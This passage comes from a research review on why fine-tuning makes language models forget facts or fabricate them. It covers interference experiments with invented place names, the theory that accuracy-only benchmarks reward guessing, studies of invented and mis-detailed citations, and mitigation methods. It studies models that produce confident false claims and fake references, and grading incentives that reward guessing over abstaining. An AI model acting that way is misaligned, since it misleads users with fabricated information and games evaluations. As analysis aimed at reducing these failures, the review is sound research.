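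On the behavioural account, which they trace partly to Schulman, the model forgets because SFT has taught it to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. They argue that any unfamiliar facts would then do about the same damage, whatever names appeared in them. On the capacity account, the model has limited room and new facts push out old ones, so the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. On the interference account, facts about similar things share parts of the network, so learning a new fact disturbs the old facts that resemble it but not the others.

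More than one of these could be true at once, but they make different predictions about which new facts do harm.

### Forgetting begins as the new facts go in

The researchers first repeated the PaLM 2 experiment on smaller open models, mainly a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used four types of question, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is in. The training set had 8,000 facts that the base model always got right and 8,000 that it never got right. They tested the model on other facts that the base model had always got right.

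During the first one or two passes, the model learned what kind of answer the questions called for, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 percent. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96 percent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

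Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model had answered less reliably. On MaybeKnown facts, which the base model got right only with some prompts, accuracy fell from about 64 to 43 percent, a loss of 21 points. The loss on well-known facts, measured from the same starting point, was 13 points.

The results were different for WeaklyKnown questions, which the base model answered correctly about 15 to 17 percent of the time. Training on the full mixture left accuracy at about 14 percent, but training only on well-known facts cut it to 4 or 5 percent. A model can therefore get worse at producing some facts even when its training data contains no new ones. The researchers suggest that training on easy facts makes it harder for the model to retrieve more difficult ones. This would fit the earlier finding that partly known facts make the best training examples.

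The effect was smaller on ordinary instructions. The team fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca training set and tested it on facts it had known well. Accuracy rose from 82 percent to a peak of 87, then fell to 79.5. The net loss from the start was 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions.

### A million invented places

To distinguish between the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. They built some of the names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible countries and the training settings were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

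With a million place-like names, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers it fell by 0 to 4 points, whether the model learned a thousand new facts or a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels made almost no difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million place-like names and by 4 points with a million random identifiers.

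This is good evidence against the capacity account, at least for a million short facts. If the model had been running out of capacity, learning the random identifiers should have made it forget old facts too.

In a further test, the researchers varied the similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each place-like name with random ones, then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities. A value of 1 means two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

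| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Place-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity existed before fine-tuning, so the training can't have created it. The researchers also found that the representations of known places moved by about 5 percent in the first pass of training with either kind of name. After that, they moved no further with random identifiers but reached about 11 percent with place-like names.

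### Why Bergadena would disturb Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory. The model turns each subject, such as Milan, into a list of numbers called a key. The memory combines this key with what it has stored to score every possible answer, and for Milan, Italy should score highest.

The model keeps all its facts in the same memory. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece changes the memory so that Bergadena's key gives Greece a higher score, but any key that resembles Bergadena's picks up part of the change. For a small training step, the score of answer y for Milan changes by

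η · [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] · (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and u_y is the direction in the network's output that represents answer y. The vector ū is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current predictions for Bergadena. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. The first two factors set the size of the push towards Greece, and the overlap determines how much of it reaches Milan.

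Suppose the first two factors come to 0.1 for Greece. If the keys overlap by 0.7, Greece gains 0.07 points as an answer for Milan. If a random identifier's key overlaps with Milan's by only 0.05, Greece gains 0.005. Neither change matters by itself if Italy leads by 2 points, but the model is learning thousands of new places. Their pushes go towards many countries and partly cancel out. According to the theory, the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of

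S = number of new facts × average squared overlap with Milan's key

The model forgets where Milan is when the remaining pushes exceed Italy's lead. Facts with a small lead are easier to forget, which would explain why the model forgot more of the MaybeKnown facts.

The theory relies on several simplifications. It assumes that the keys stay fixed, although the researchers' measurements show that they move. Its main result also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the invented places shared a limited number of countries. The researchers therefore claim only that the theory predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

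Even that claim conflicts with the results if one puts the measured similarities into the formula. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give an S of about 200,000, while 10,000 place-like names with a similarity of 0.71 give about 5,000. The random identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the place-like names. This may be because much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and causes no interference. The experiments support the general idea that overlap causes interference, but the formula needs a better measure of overlap.

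### Does interference rule out guessing?

Kaplan and colleagues write that the difference between the two kinds of name is hard to explain by behaviour alone. The model saw the same number of unfamiliar facts in both cases and gave an answer to every one. If learning to answer unfamiliar questions had caused the forgetting, the random identifiers should have done as much harm as the place-like names.

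This counts against the general habit of guessing that Gekhman and colleagues suggested as the reason PaLM 2 lost facts, but it does not rule out a habit that depends on the kind of question. A model might learn to guess when it sees an identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still rely on its knowledge when it sees a city. Place-like names would spread the habit to real cities more easily, so a guessing habit could produce the same pattern. The wrong answers would help to distinguish guessing from interference. Interference predicts that the model will place Milan in the countries of the invented towns most similar to it, while a general habit of guessing gives no reason to expect those countries in particular.

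The experiments provide much less evidence about fabrication. Every test question was about a fact that the base model knew, so the drop in accuracy measures only forgetting. A model that had learned to guess could still answer every familiar question correctly, as copy A does. Training on the random identifiers might have taught the model to name a country for any identifier without lowering its accuracy on known facts.

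Researchers could test this with the same setup by asking the trained model about invented places that weren't in the training set and counting how often it names a country instead of saying that it doesn't know. They would need to start with a model that sometimes abstains.

Experiments that allowed abstention found an effect of the kind Schulman predicted. Kang and colleagues relabelled the answers to unfamiliar training questions, and those answers determined whether the model guessed or abstained on new unfamiliar questions. In the August 2026 study by Becker and colleagues, the model trained only on familiar claims refused to write far more biographies than the one trained on unfamiliar claims.

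Interference is therefore the best current explanation of forgetting, but the guessing argument may still hold for fabrication. The same unfamiliar fact could cause both.

### Confident errors before any fine-tuning

Fabrication can also start earlier, during pretraining. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues observed this in *How do language models learn facts?*, where they trained a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer.

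The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how common each attribute value was, such as how many people came from each city. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the level achievable with these frequencies but no information about individual people. It began to connect names with the right attributes only after this plateau.

The researchers also tested the model on people who weren't in its training data. The best possible predictions for them would match the overall frequencies. But as soon as the model began to learn facts about people in the training data, its predictions about everyone else became overconfident. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so its confidence gave some indication of what it had learned.

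Knowledge and fabrication thus appeared together, without any question-answering demonstrations. A likely reason is that the model had learned that a name determines a person's attributes and applied this to names it had never seen.

Fine-tuning the same model on new people then made its performance on the old ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, but fine-tuning on people it had already learned about caused no such damage. The network's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, hardly changed, and a much simpler network with no attention reproduced the main results. These findings suggest that fine-tuning damaged the stored associations themselves, as the interference account predicts.

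The timing doesn't match the work on Qwen, where most of the forgetting came later, as the model learned the new facts. Mixing familiar people into the fine-tuning data reduced the small model's final loss but not its initial collapse, so the makeup of the training data may not explain the difference. A model this small, trained only on artificial biographies, may also behave differently from a chat model.

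### Facts that the model has but can't produce

A model can also give a wrong answer because it has stored a fact but can't recall it in reply to a particular question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They tested this by asking the model to complete the sentence and by asking it a question after the passage, and passing either test was enough. They counted the fact as known only if the model also passed four questions asked without the passage. For example, two asked where Oasis played, and two asked which band played there. The model passed a question if, over eight attempts, it got more than half of the gradable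 answers right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Even with reasoning, they failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall failures became a larger part of the remaining errors.

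Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because the test for encoding is much easier to pass than the test for knowing. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions 99 percent of the time, but all four only 66 percent of the time. It would appear to have encoded nearly every fact but to be unable to recall a third of them, even though it was equally likely to pass every question.

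Other results are harder to explain this way. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from popular ones. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Most models did worse on questions that reversed the order in the source, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. Models built to reason also recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. One would expect this if reasoning mainly helps a model find something it has stored.

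Some apparent forgetting after SFT may therefore be a failure to recall facts the model still stores. Kaplan and colleagues consider this possible, and the drop in accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts after training on familiar ones also suggests it. Researchers could check by giving a fine-tuned model the original passages or letting it reason before it answers. If the model then recalled the lost facts, the forgetting would be easier to reverse than if the facts had been erased.

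### Why a base model makes false statements

The behaviour of the small model trained on invented biographies raises the question of whether fabrication needs SFT at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it starts in pretraining for statistical reasons and persists because of how developers grade models. They define hallucination as any plausible false statement, so their theory covers fabrication as well as mistakes like miscounting letters, but it does not cover forgetting after fine-tuning.

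"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's lead author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument compares writing an answer with judging whether an answer is valid. A language model can serve as a judge if one treats every answer above a certain probability as valid and the rest as false. Half of the answers it has to judge are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

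share of false answers ≥ 2 · (judging error) − V/E − δ

The judging error is the share of answers the model puts in the wrong group. V is the largest number of valid answers any question has, and E is the smallest number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to its high-probability answers and the share of the training text that those answers make up.

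Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 percent of the people it might be asked about and has no information about the rest. For each person in the second group, it gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1 in 365. The proof sets the threshold for judging a date valid at 1 in 364, because there are 364 wrong dates. Every date for these people falls below that threshold, so the model judges them all false, including the right one. It misjudges 20 percent of the valid answers and none of the errors, for an average judging error of 10 percent. V/E is 1/364 and δ is zero, so at least 19.7 percent of its answers must be false. The true figure is 19.9 percent, because the model guesses an unknown birthday correctly once in 365 times.

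The model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know" about strangers. But if its training text always states a date, abstaining 20 percent of the time makes δ equal to 0.2, and the guarantee no longer holds. In this example, the model can avoid errors only by departing from that text.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave its high-probability answers too much or too little probability in total, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss. A well-trained model has no such easy improvement left. As evidence, they cite GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

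### How many errors to expect

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory also estimates how often a base model will fail. It uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data. If 20 percent of the birthday examples are singletons, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20 percent of birthday questions.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all, and the share of these singletons estimates how often the next question will be about an unseen fact. The argument doesn't require the model to get the singletons wrong.

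The exact bound also subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of examples. With a million examples, this allowance is nearly 12 points, so if the singleton rate is 20 percent, the error rate must be at least about 8 percent, even with perfect calibration. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18 percent.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors and that later questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text. The singleton result also assumes that each fact has a single random answer, unrelated to any other, that can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are unrealistic but expect that real conditions would usually lead to more errors. They also count an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten, so their theory is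 of little use for predicting how many false claims a long biography will contain.

The findings on recall limit how far the singleton argument can explain the errors of the largest models. Most of these models' failures on prominent facts from Wikipedia seem to involve facts they had encoded. The more general theorem still allows for such failures, but it shows only that a model that is bad at recognising valid answers must produce false ones. A model that recognises valid answers well may still produce many false ones, as most of the models tested by Calderon and colleagues did on reversed questions.

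### Why grading can reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. One model answers 60 correctly and abstains on the rest. Another answers the same 60 correctly, guesses at the other 40, and gets 4 of those right. The guessing model scores 64 and the other scores 60, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the guessing model, even though it gives 36 false answers.

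Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they think an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and they want those benchmarks to penalise errors.

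The researchers argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain. However, models that abstain leave more questions unanswered.

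A model with a search engine can look up what it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces errors. But when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

A more serious weakness is the lack of direct evidence that benchmark grading causes fabrication in finished chat models. Vempala, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title. The proof about grading shows what a model would do if it were trying to get the highest score, but not how much benchmark scores influence training. Kang and colleagues provide some experimental support. Their models guessed or abstained depending on how the RL scoring treated abstentions, but the researchers set that scoring themselves.

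The argument has since appeared in *Nature*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again attribute hallucinations to both next-word pretraining and tests that reward only accuracy.

### What this leaves for SFT to explain

Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication to pretraining and grading, but the general version of their theory also covers SFT on demonstrations. It applies to any training in which a model fits the distribution of valid answers to questions. They mention learning from another model's answers as an example, and SFT minimises the same loss.

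In the birthday example, the model had to make errors to stay calibrated because the text always stated a date. If the demonstrations said "I don't know" for exactly the people the model knew nothing about, it could match them perfectly and stay calibrated without making errors, so the theorem would no longer guarantee false answers. The theorem can therefore be seen as a more general form of the guessing argument, in which the demonstrations help determine whether the model guesses or says "I don't know" when it lacks knowledge.

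The relabelling tests support the same conclusion, because neither pretraining nor benchmark grading can explain why models with the same base behaved differently. But SFT may often preserve a tendency that pretraining created, and no experiment has measured how much of a finished chat model's fabrication comes from each stage.

The cause of forgetting is clearer. Neither the theorem nor the argument about grading explains why a model would lose facts it used to know. In the experiments with Qwen, copies of the same base model were fine-tuned with or without unfamiliar facts. Only those trained on the unfamiliar facts lost much of what they had known well, so the loss came from the fine-tuning data.

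## Invented references

If a language model cites a paper that doesn't exist, it can't have forgotten its details. An invented reference is therefore a clearer case of fabrication than a wrong date, although the model may have failed to recall a real paper it could have cited instead. Invented references are also easy to detect, because publishers want people to find what they publish. For these reasons, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* that researchers use them as biologists use the fruit fly, as a convenient way to learn about a wider problem.

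References list authors, year, title and journal in a regular form that a model can learn quickly. Their content is mostly arbitrary, because it's hard to tell from a paper's subject who wrote it or when. Most papers also get few citations, so a model has few chances to learn the details. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), Niimi found in 2025 that models' accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count.

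Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of giving the right author for a citation, 0.05 for the title, 0.4 for the journal and 0.2 for the year. If these chances are independent, the whole reference is right with probability

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0012

or about once in 830 attempts. The other 829 references look just as convincing.

For papers the model knows, the details tend to be right together. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics, without web search. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct listed 15 references at a time, it got the authors right 13.1 percent of the time, the title 40.2, the year 40.6, the journal or conference 38.6 and the DOI (a permanent identifier) 53.5. If these were independent, about 0.4 percent of the references would be wholly correct, but 8.0 percent were. The calculation above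 therefore applies only to papers the model hardly knows.

### What a cited paper in a training answer rewards

In *Post-training*, a University of Toronto lecture, Maddison (2025) shows a demonstration from OpenAssistant. The prompt asks for a short introduction to monopsony, a market with only one buyer, with examples from the labour market and relevant research. The answer cites a 2013 article by Bivens and Mishel and gives its journal, volume and page numbers.

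Suppose the base model doesn't know this article and gives its four main details the probabilities above. The loss on these details is −ln 0.0012, or about 6.7. If the model also gives a probability of only 0.1 to ending the answer with a reference, that adds 2.3. Raising this probability to 0.9 cuts the added loss to 0.1. As with the film about Han Solo, learning the general habit lowers the loss on many demonstrations, while learning the title lowers it on only one, so training rewards the model for citing something whether or not it knows a suitable paper.

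This demonstration also seems to misuse the article. It cites it as evidence that a few large companies control much of retail and fast food, but the article's title is about the pay of executives and financial professionals. Even a model that knew the article could learn from this example to cite real references for claims they don't support.

### Testing whether fine-tuning is responsible

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes four experiments, one of which counts invented citations in the base, SFT, preference-trained and RL versions of the same models. Some questions have no correct citation, so any reference a model gives for these is invented. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before querying any model. They reason that an evaluator who doesn't look up a reference can't tell an invented one from a real one, so training could reward both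 equally. Another experiment therefore trains a preference model only on the surface features of citations and checks whether it prefers answers from models that have had this training.

Comparing models before and after SFT can show whether they invent more references afterward, but not whether unfamiliar citations in the demonstrations are the cause. To test that, researchers would have to fine-tune two copies of a base model on answers that differ only in whether the base model learned about the cited papers during pretraining.

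Chen and colleagues found negligible differences between the base and chat versions of Qwen3-30B. With five references per request, the base version got 57.1 percent of the titles right and the chat version 55.2 percent. However, both had to fill in a fixed form with five fields for each reference and had no option to decline. The comparison shows that the later training hardly changed what the model could recall, but not whether it made the model more likely to invent references instead of declining.

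The same study includes Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The 14-billion-parameter model got 10.9 percent of titles right when it listed 15 references, compared with 29.1 percent for Qwen's own chat model of that size. The gap was much smaller at 32 billion parameters, 35.8 percent against 40.2 percent. Fine-tuning data can apparently affect how well a model recalls papers, but this effect is more like forgetting than a habit of guessing.

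Neither comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliar citations. The link between unfamiliar citations and invented references is inferred from experiments on other facts, such as the relabelling tests.

### Could the model have abstained?

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models can recognise references they had invented. They asked each of six models to list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched Bing for the exact titles. GPT-4 had invented 46.8 percent of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6 percent. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99.

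The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in separate sessions. They asked whether each work existed, ten times for each version of the question, and asked three times who had written it. Author lists that differ between attempts suggest that the model is guessing. When GPT-4's titles were ranked by how closely their author lists agreed, a randomly chosen real title had about an 88 percent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen invented one (a score of 0.878). The best direct question did about as well, and combining the methods did better.

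GPT-4 therefore had much of the information it needed to leave out the invented titles. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that training is only part of the problem and that generating answers differently could help. Their result fits the guessing argument, since demonstrations that always give a reference don't reward a model for leaving one out when it is uncertain.

The method worked poorly for the smaller models and needs many extra questions for each title. It can also fail when a model is consistently wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

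Obscure papers seem harder for a model to judge than invented ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about made-up papers and about real ones with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the made-up papers. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure paper leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. A specialist who writes demonstrations may well cite obscure papers like these.

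### How often models invent references

The broadest recent test is in biomedicine. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models without web search to supply it in full. They searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and checked near matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent contained an invented reference. Among responses from the five models first released in 2026, 35.3 percent did.

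Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing. The models again worked from memory, and a program looked up their references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The table gives examples from both studies.

| Model | Study | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Topaz and colleagues | 10.2% |
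| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Topaz and colleagues | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Topaz and colleagues | 33.6% |
| Ministral 3B | Topaz and colleagues | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Naser | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Naser | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Naser | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Naser | 56.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1 percent of cases. When it did answer, 21.3 percent of its references were invented. Of the other models tested, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3 percent of the time.

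Both studies probably overstate the rates for ordinary use. Of the 69 biomedical passages, 50 came from papers whose published version already contained an invented reference, and sources for these passages may be unusually hard to find. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the program had classed as invented, and the model found that 8 were real.

The rate also depends heavily on the request. Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that 18 percent of GPT-4's references were invented, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025). That is well under half the rate Agrawal and colleagues found for GPT-4 that year. Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews on many subjects, while Agrawal and colleagues asked for lists of computer science titles. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured rates from 14 to 95 percent across 13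 models and various fields.

When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. He concludes that the request causes the fabrication. The request does trigger it, but asking for references is ordinary, and a model could decline when it can't supply a suitable real one.

### Real papers with the wrong details

Counting only invented titles makes models look more reliable than they are. In the biomedical test, 30.9 percent of responses named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal and year were nearly always right in these responses, but the author list was right only about half the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was usually correct and the model had made up the others. Texts that cite a paper often shorten its author list to the first author and "et al.", which would explain why models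 learn that name best.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 percent of responses. But Opus got every detail right in 54.6 percent of its responses, and Sonnet in 19.9 percent. No model did better than Opus 4.6. Across all 26 models, 14.9 percent of responses had every detail right.

A further 12 percent of responses had a real title but no identifier that led to the paper. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Readers can often still find the right paper after such a mistake, which is impossible when the reference is invented.

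### What search changes

A correct reference can still fail to support the claim it accompanies. Topaz and colleagues didn't check for this. Fan and colleagues asked models research questions based on published papers, followed by two further questions, and told them to cite sources. Another model then retrieved the cited sources, in full text where possible, and checked whether each reference was correct and whether its content supported the claim. The second column of figures below is the share of claims that failed either check minus the share that failed the first.

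| Model | Invented or incorrect reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference errors in both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims whose reference was correct but didn't support them, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. This may be partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources much more often. The automatic judge agreed with human checkers on 88 percent of the verdicts about content, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the remaining errors are clearly common.

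Models with search can also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems and found that between 5 and 18 percent of each system's links didn't work. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of all links were invented, though some of these pages may have existed without the archive ever saving them.

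Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for ordinary models with search. But the study included only two such agents. Google's invented 13.3 percent of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent. The difference therefore reflects one product more than agents in general. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking links, the share that didn't work fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent, although the tool couldn't classify about a fifth of the links.

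A citation with a working link can still have incorrect details. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's agent attributed a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and linked to a paper that did describe the method but had no author of that name. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the same subject. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still corrupt the details as it processes the search results.

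A stricter design lets the model choose a reference but not write one. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to search Semantic Scholar and select one of the papers it finds, so it can't cite a paper that isn't in the index. In training, the right choice is the paper that the original author cited. If that paper doesn't support the claim, the model learns to cite it anyway.

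## Ways to reduce the harm, and what they cost

Developers can change the training answers, teach the model to admit doubt, limit what each training step changes, or score the model's own answers for truth. Limiting the changes mainly reduces how many facts the model forgets, while teaching it to admit doubt and scoring its answers mainly reduce fabrication. Removing unfamiliar claims from the training answers should reduce both problems, since those claims contribute to both, but researchers have mostly tested its effect on fabrication.

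### Answers from the model's own knowledge

Training a model on more truthful answers can make it less truthful. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base version of Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with relevant documents retrieved by a search tool. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies from memory on 183 other people.

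Retrieval made the base model's biographies much more accurate, raising their FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. But a copy of the model trained on biographies written with retrieval scored 35.7, lower than the 37.9 scored by a copy trained on biographies written from memory. The guessing argument predicts this result, although the gap is small.

The gap was far larger when the researchers used DPO. The score fell to 23.5 when they used the retrieval-based biographies as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones, with an average of 12.7 correct facts and 34.9 errors per biography. When they instead fact-checked the model's own biographies and paired the best with the worst, the score rose to 41.6.

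FLAME extends this to general instructions. For prompts that call for facts, the base model writes ten answers after seeing five similar demonstrations, and these replace the human answer. Other prompts, such as requests for a story, keep their human answers. DPO then trains the model on ordinary preference pairs and on pairs in which a fact-checking system rated one answer more accurate. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over ordinary SFT and DPO. An automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers to general instructions 51.2 percent of the time, so they were no less helpful.

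Becker and colleagues found no such gain when they applied only the SFT stage of FLAME to Qwen3 4B. The 5.6-point gain was measured after both SFT and DPO, which uses fact-checked pairs. Even in the Llama 2 7B experiment, SFT on the model's own biographies left it slightly below the base model, though it did less harm than SFT on better-informed biographies. A small model also probably makes more mistakes than a 70-billion-parameter one in the answers it writes for its own training.

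Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues propose, is meant to remove those mistakes. The base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. A fact-checking system looks up each claim in Wikipedia, and another model writes the training answer using only the claims that pass.

### Removing claims the model doesn't know

Other methods keep the human answer but cut the parts unfamiliar to the model. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) split each answer into claims and used the base model's probabilities to estimate how certain it was of each. They treated the least certain quarter as unfamiliar. Cutting these claims made a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, but GPT-4o, instructed to disregard truthfulness, rated its answers less helpful. Training on the unfamiliar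 claims had apparently also taught the model to give rich, detailed answers.

To avoid this loss, Wu and colleagues developed UNIT, which keeps the whole answer and adds a list of doubtful claims at the end. Models trained this way were about as helpful and truthful as before, but their lists were a poor guide to which claims were false. One way to score the lists is to average the share of false claims they include and the share of true claims they leave out. Random choices would score 50 percent, and UNIT scored only 50 to 55 percent. Choosing claims by the best possible cut-off on the same measure of certainty would have scored about 62 percent.

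Recall Rewrite, the other method from Becker and colleagues, questions the base model about each claim instead of relying on its probabilities. The researchers used the same recall test to measure how much of the OpenAssistant data was unfamiliar. GPT-5 mini removes the claims that the base model can't recall and keeps the answer's structure and style. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

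The table shows how Qwen3 4B did on 500 biographies after training on each version of the OpenAssistant answers. The UNIT row is for the version that cuts doubtful claims. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
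| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT, claims cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite eliminated more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also about half of the supported ones. Nearly all of the lost information was in biographies that the model refused to write. The biographies it did write had about 10 supported claims each, the same as after standard SFT, and about 8 unsupported claims, down from about 18. Part of that drop may again come from the refusals, which left the model with easier subjects.

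Cutting claims with UNIT's measure removed about a third of the unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones. This may be the better choice for a developer who doesn't want a model that refuses half of all requests for biographies. On WildHalu, it raised the supported share from 76.6 to 81.2 percent without a single refusal. Recall Rewrite reached 84.2 percent there, but with 55 refusals and about a quarter fewer supported claims than standard SFT.

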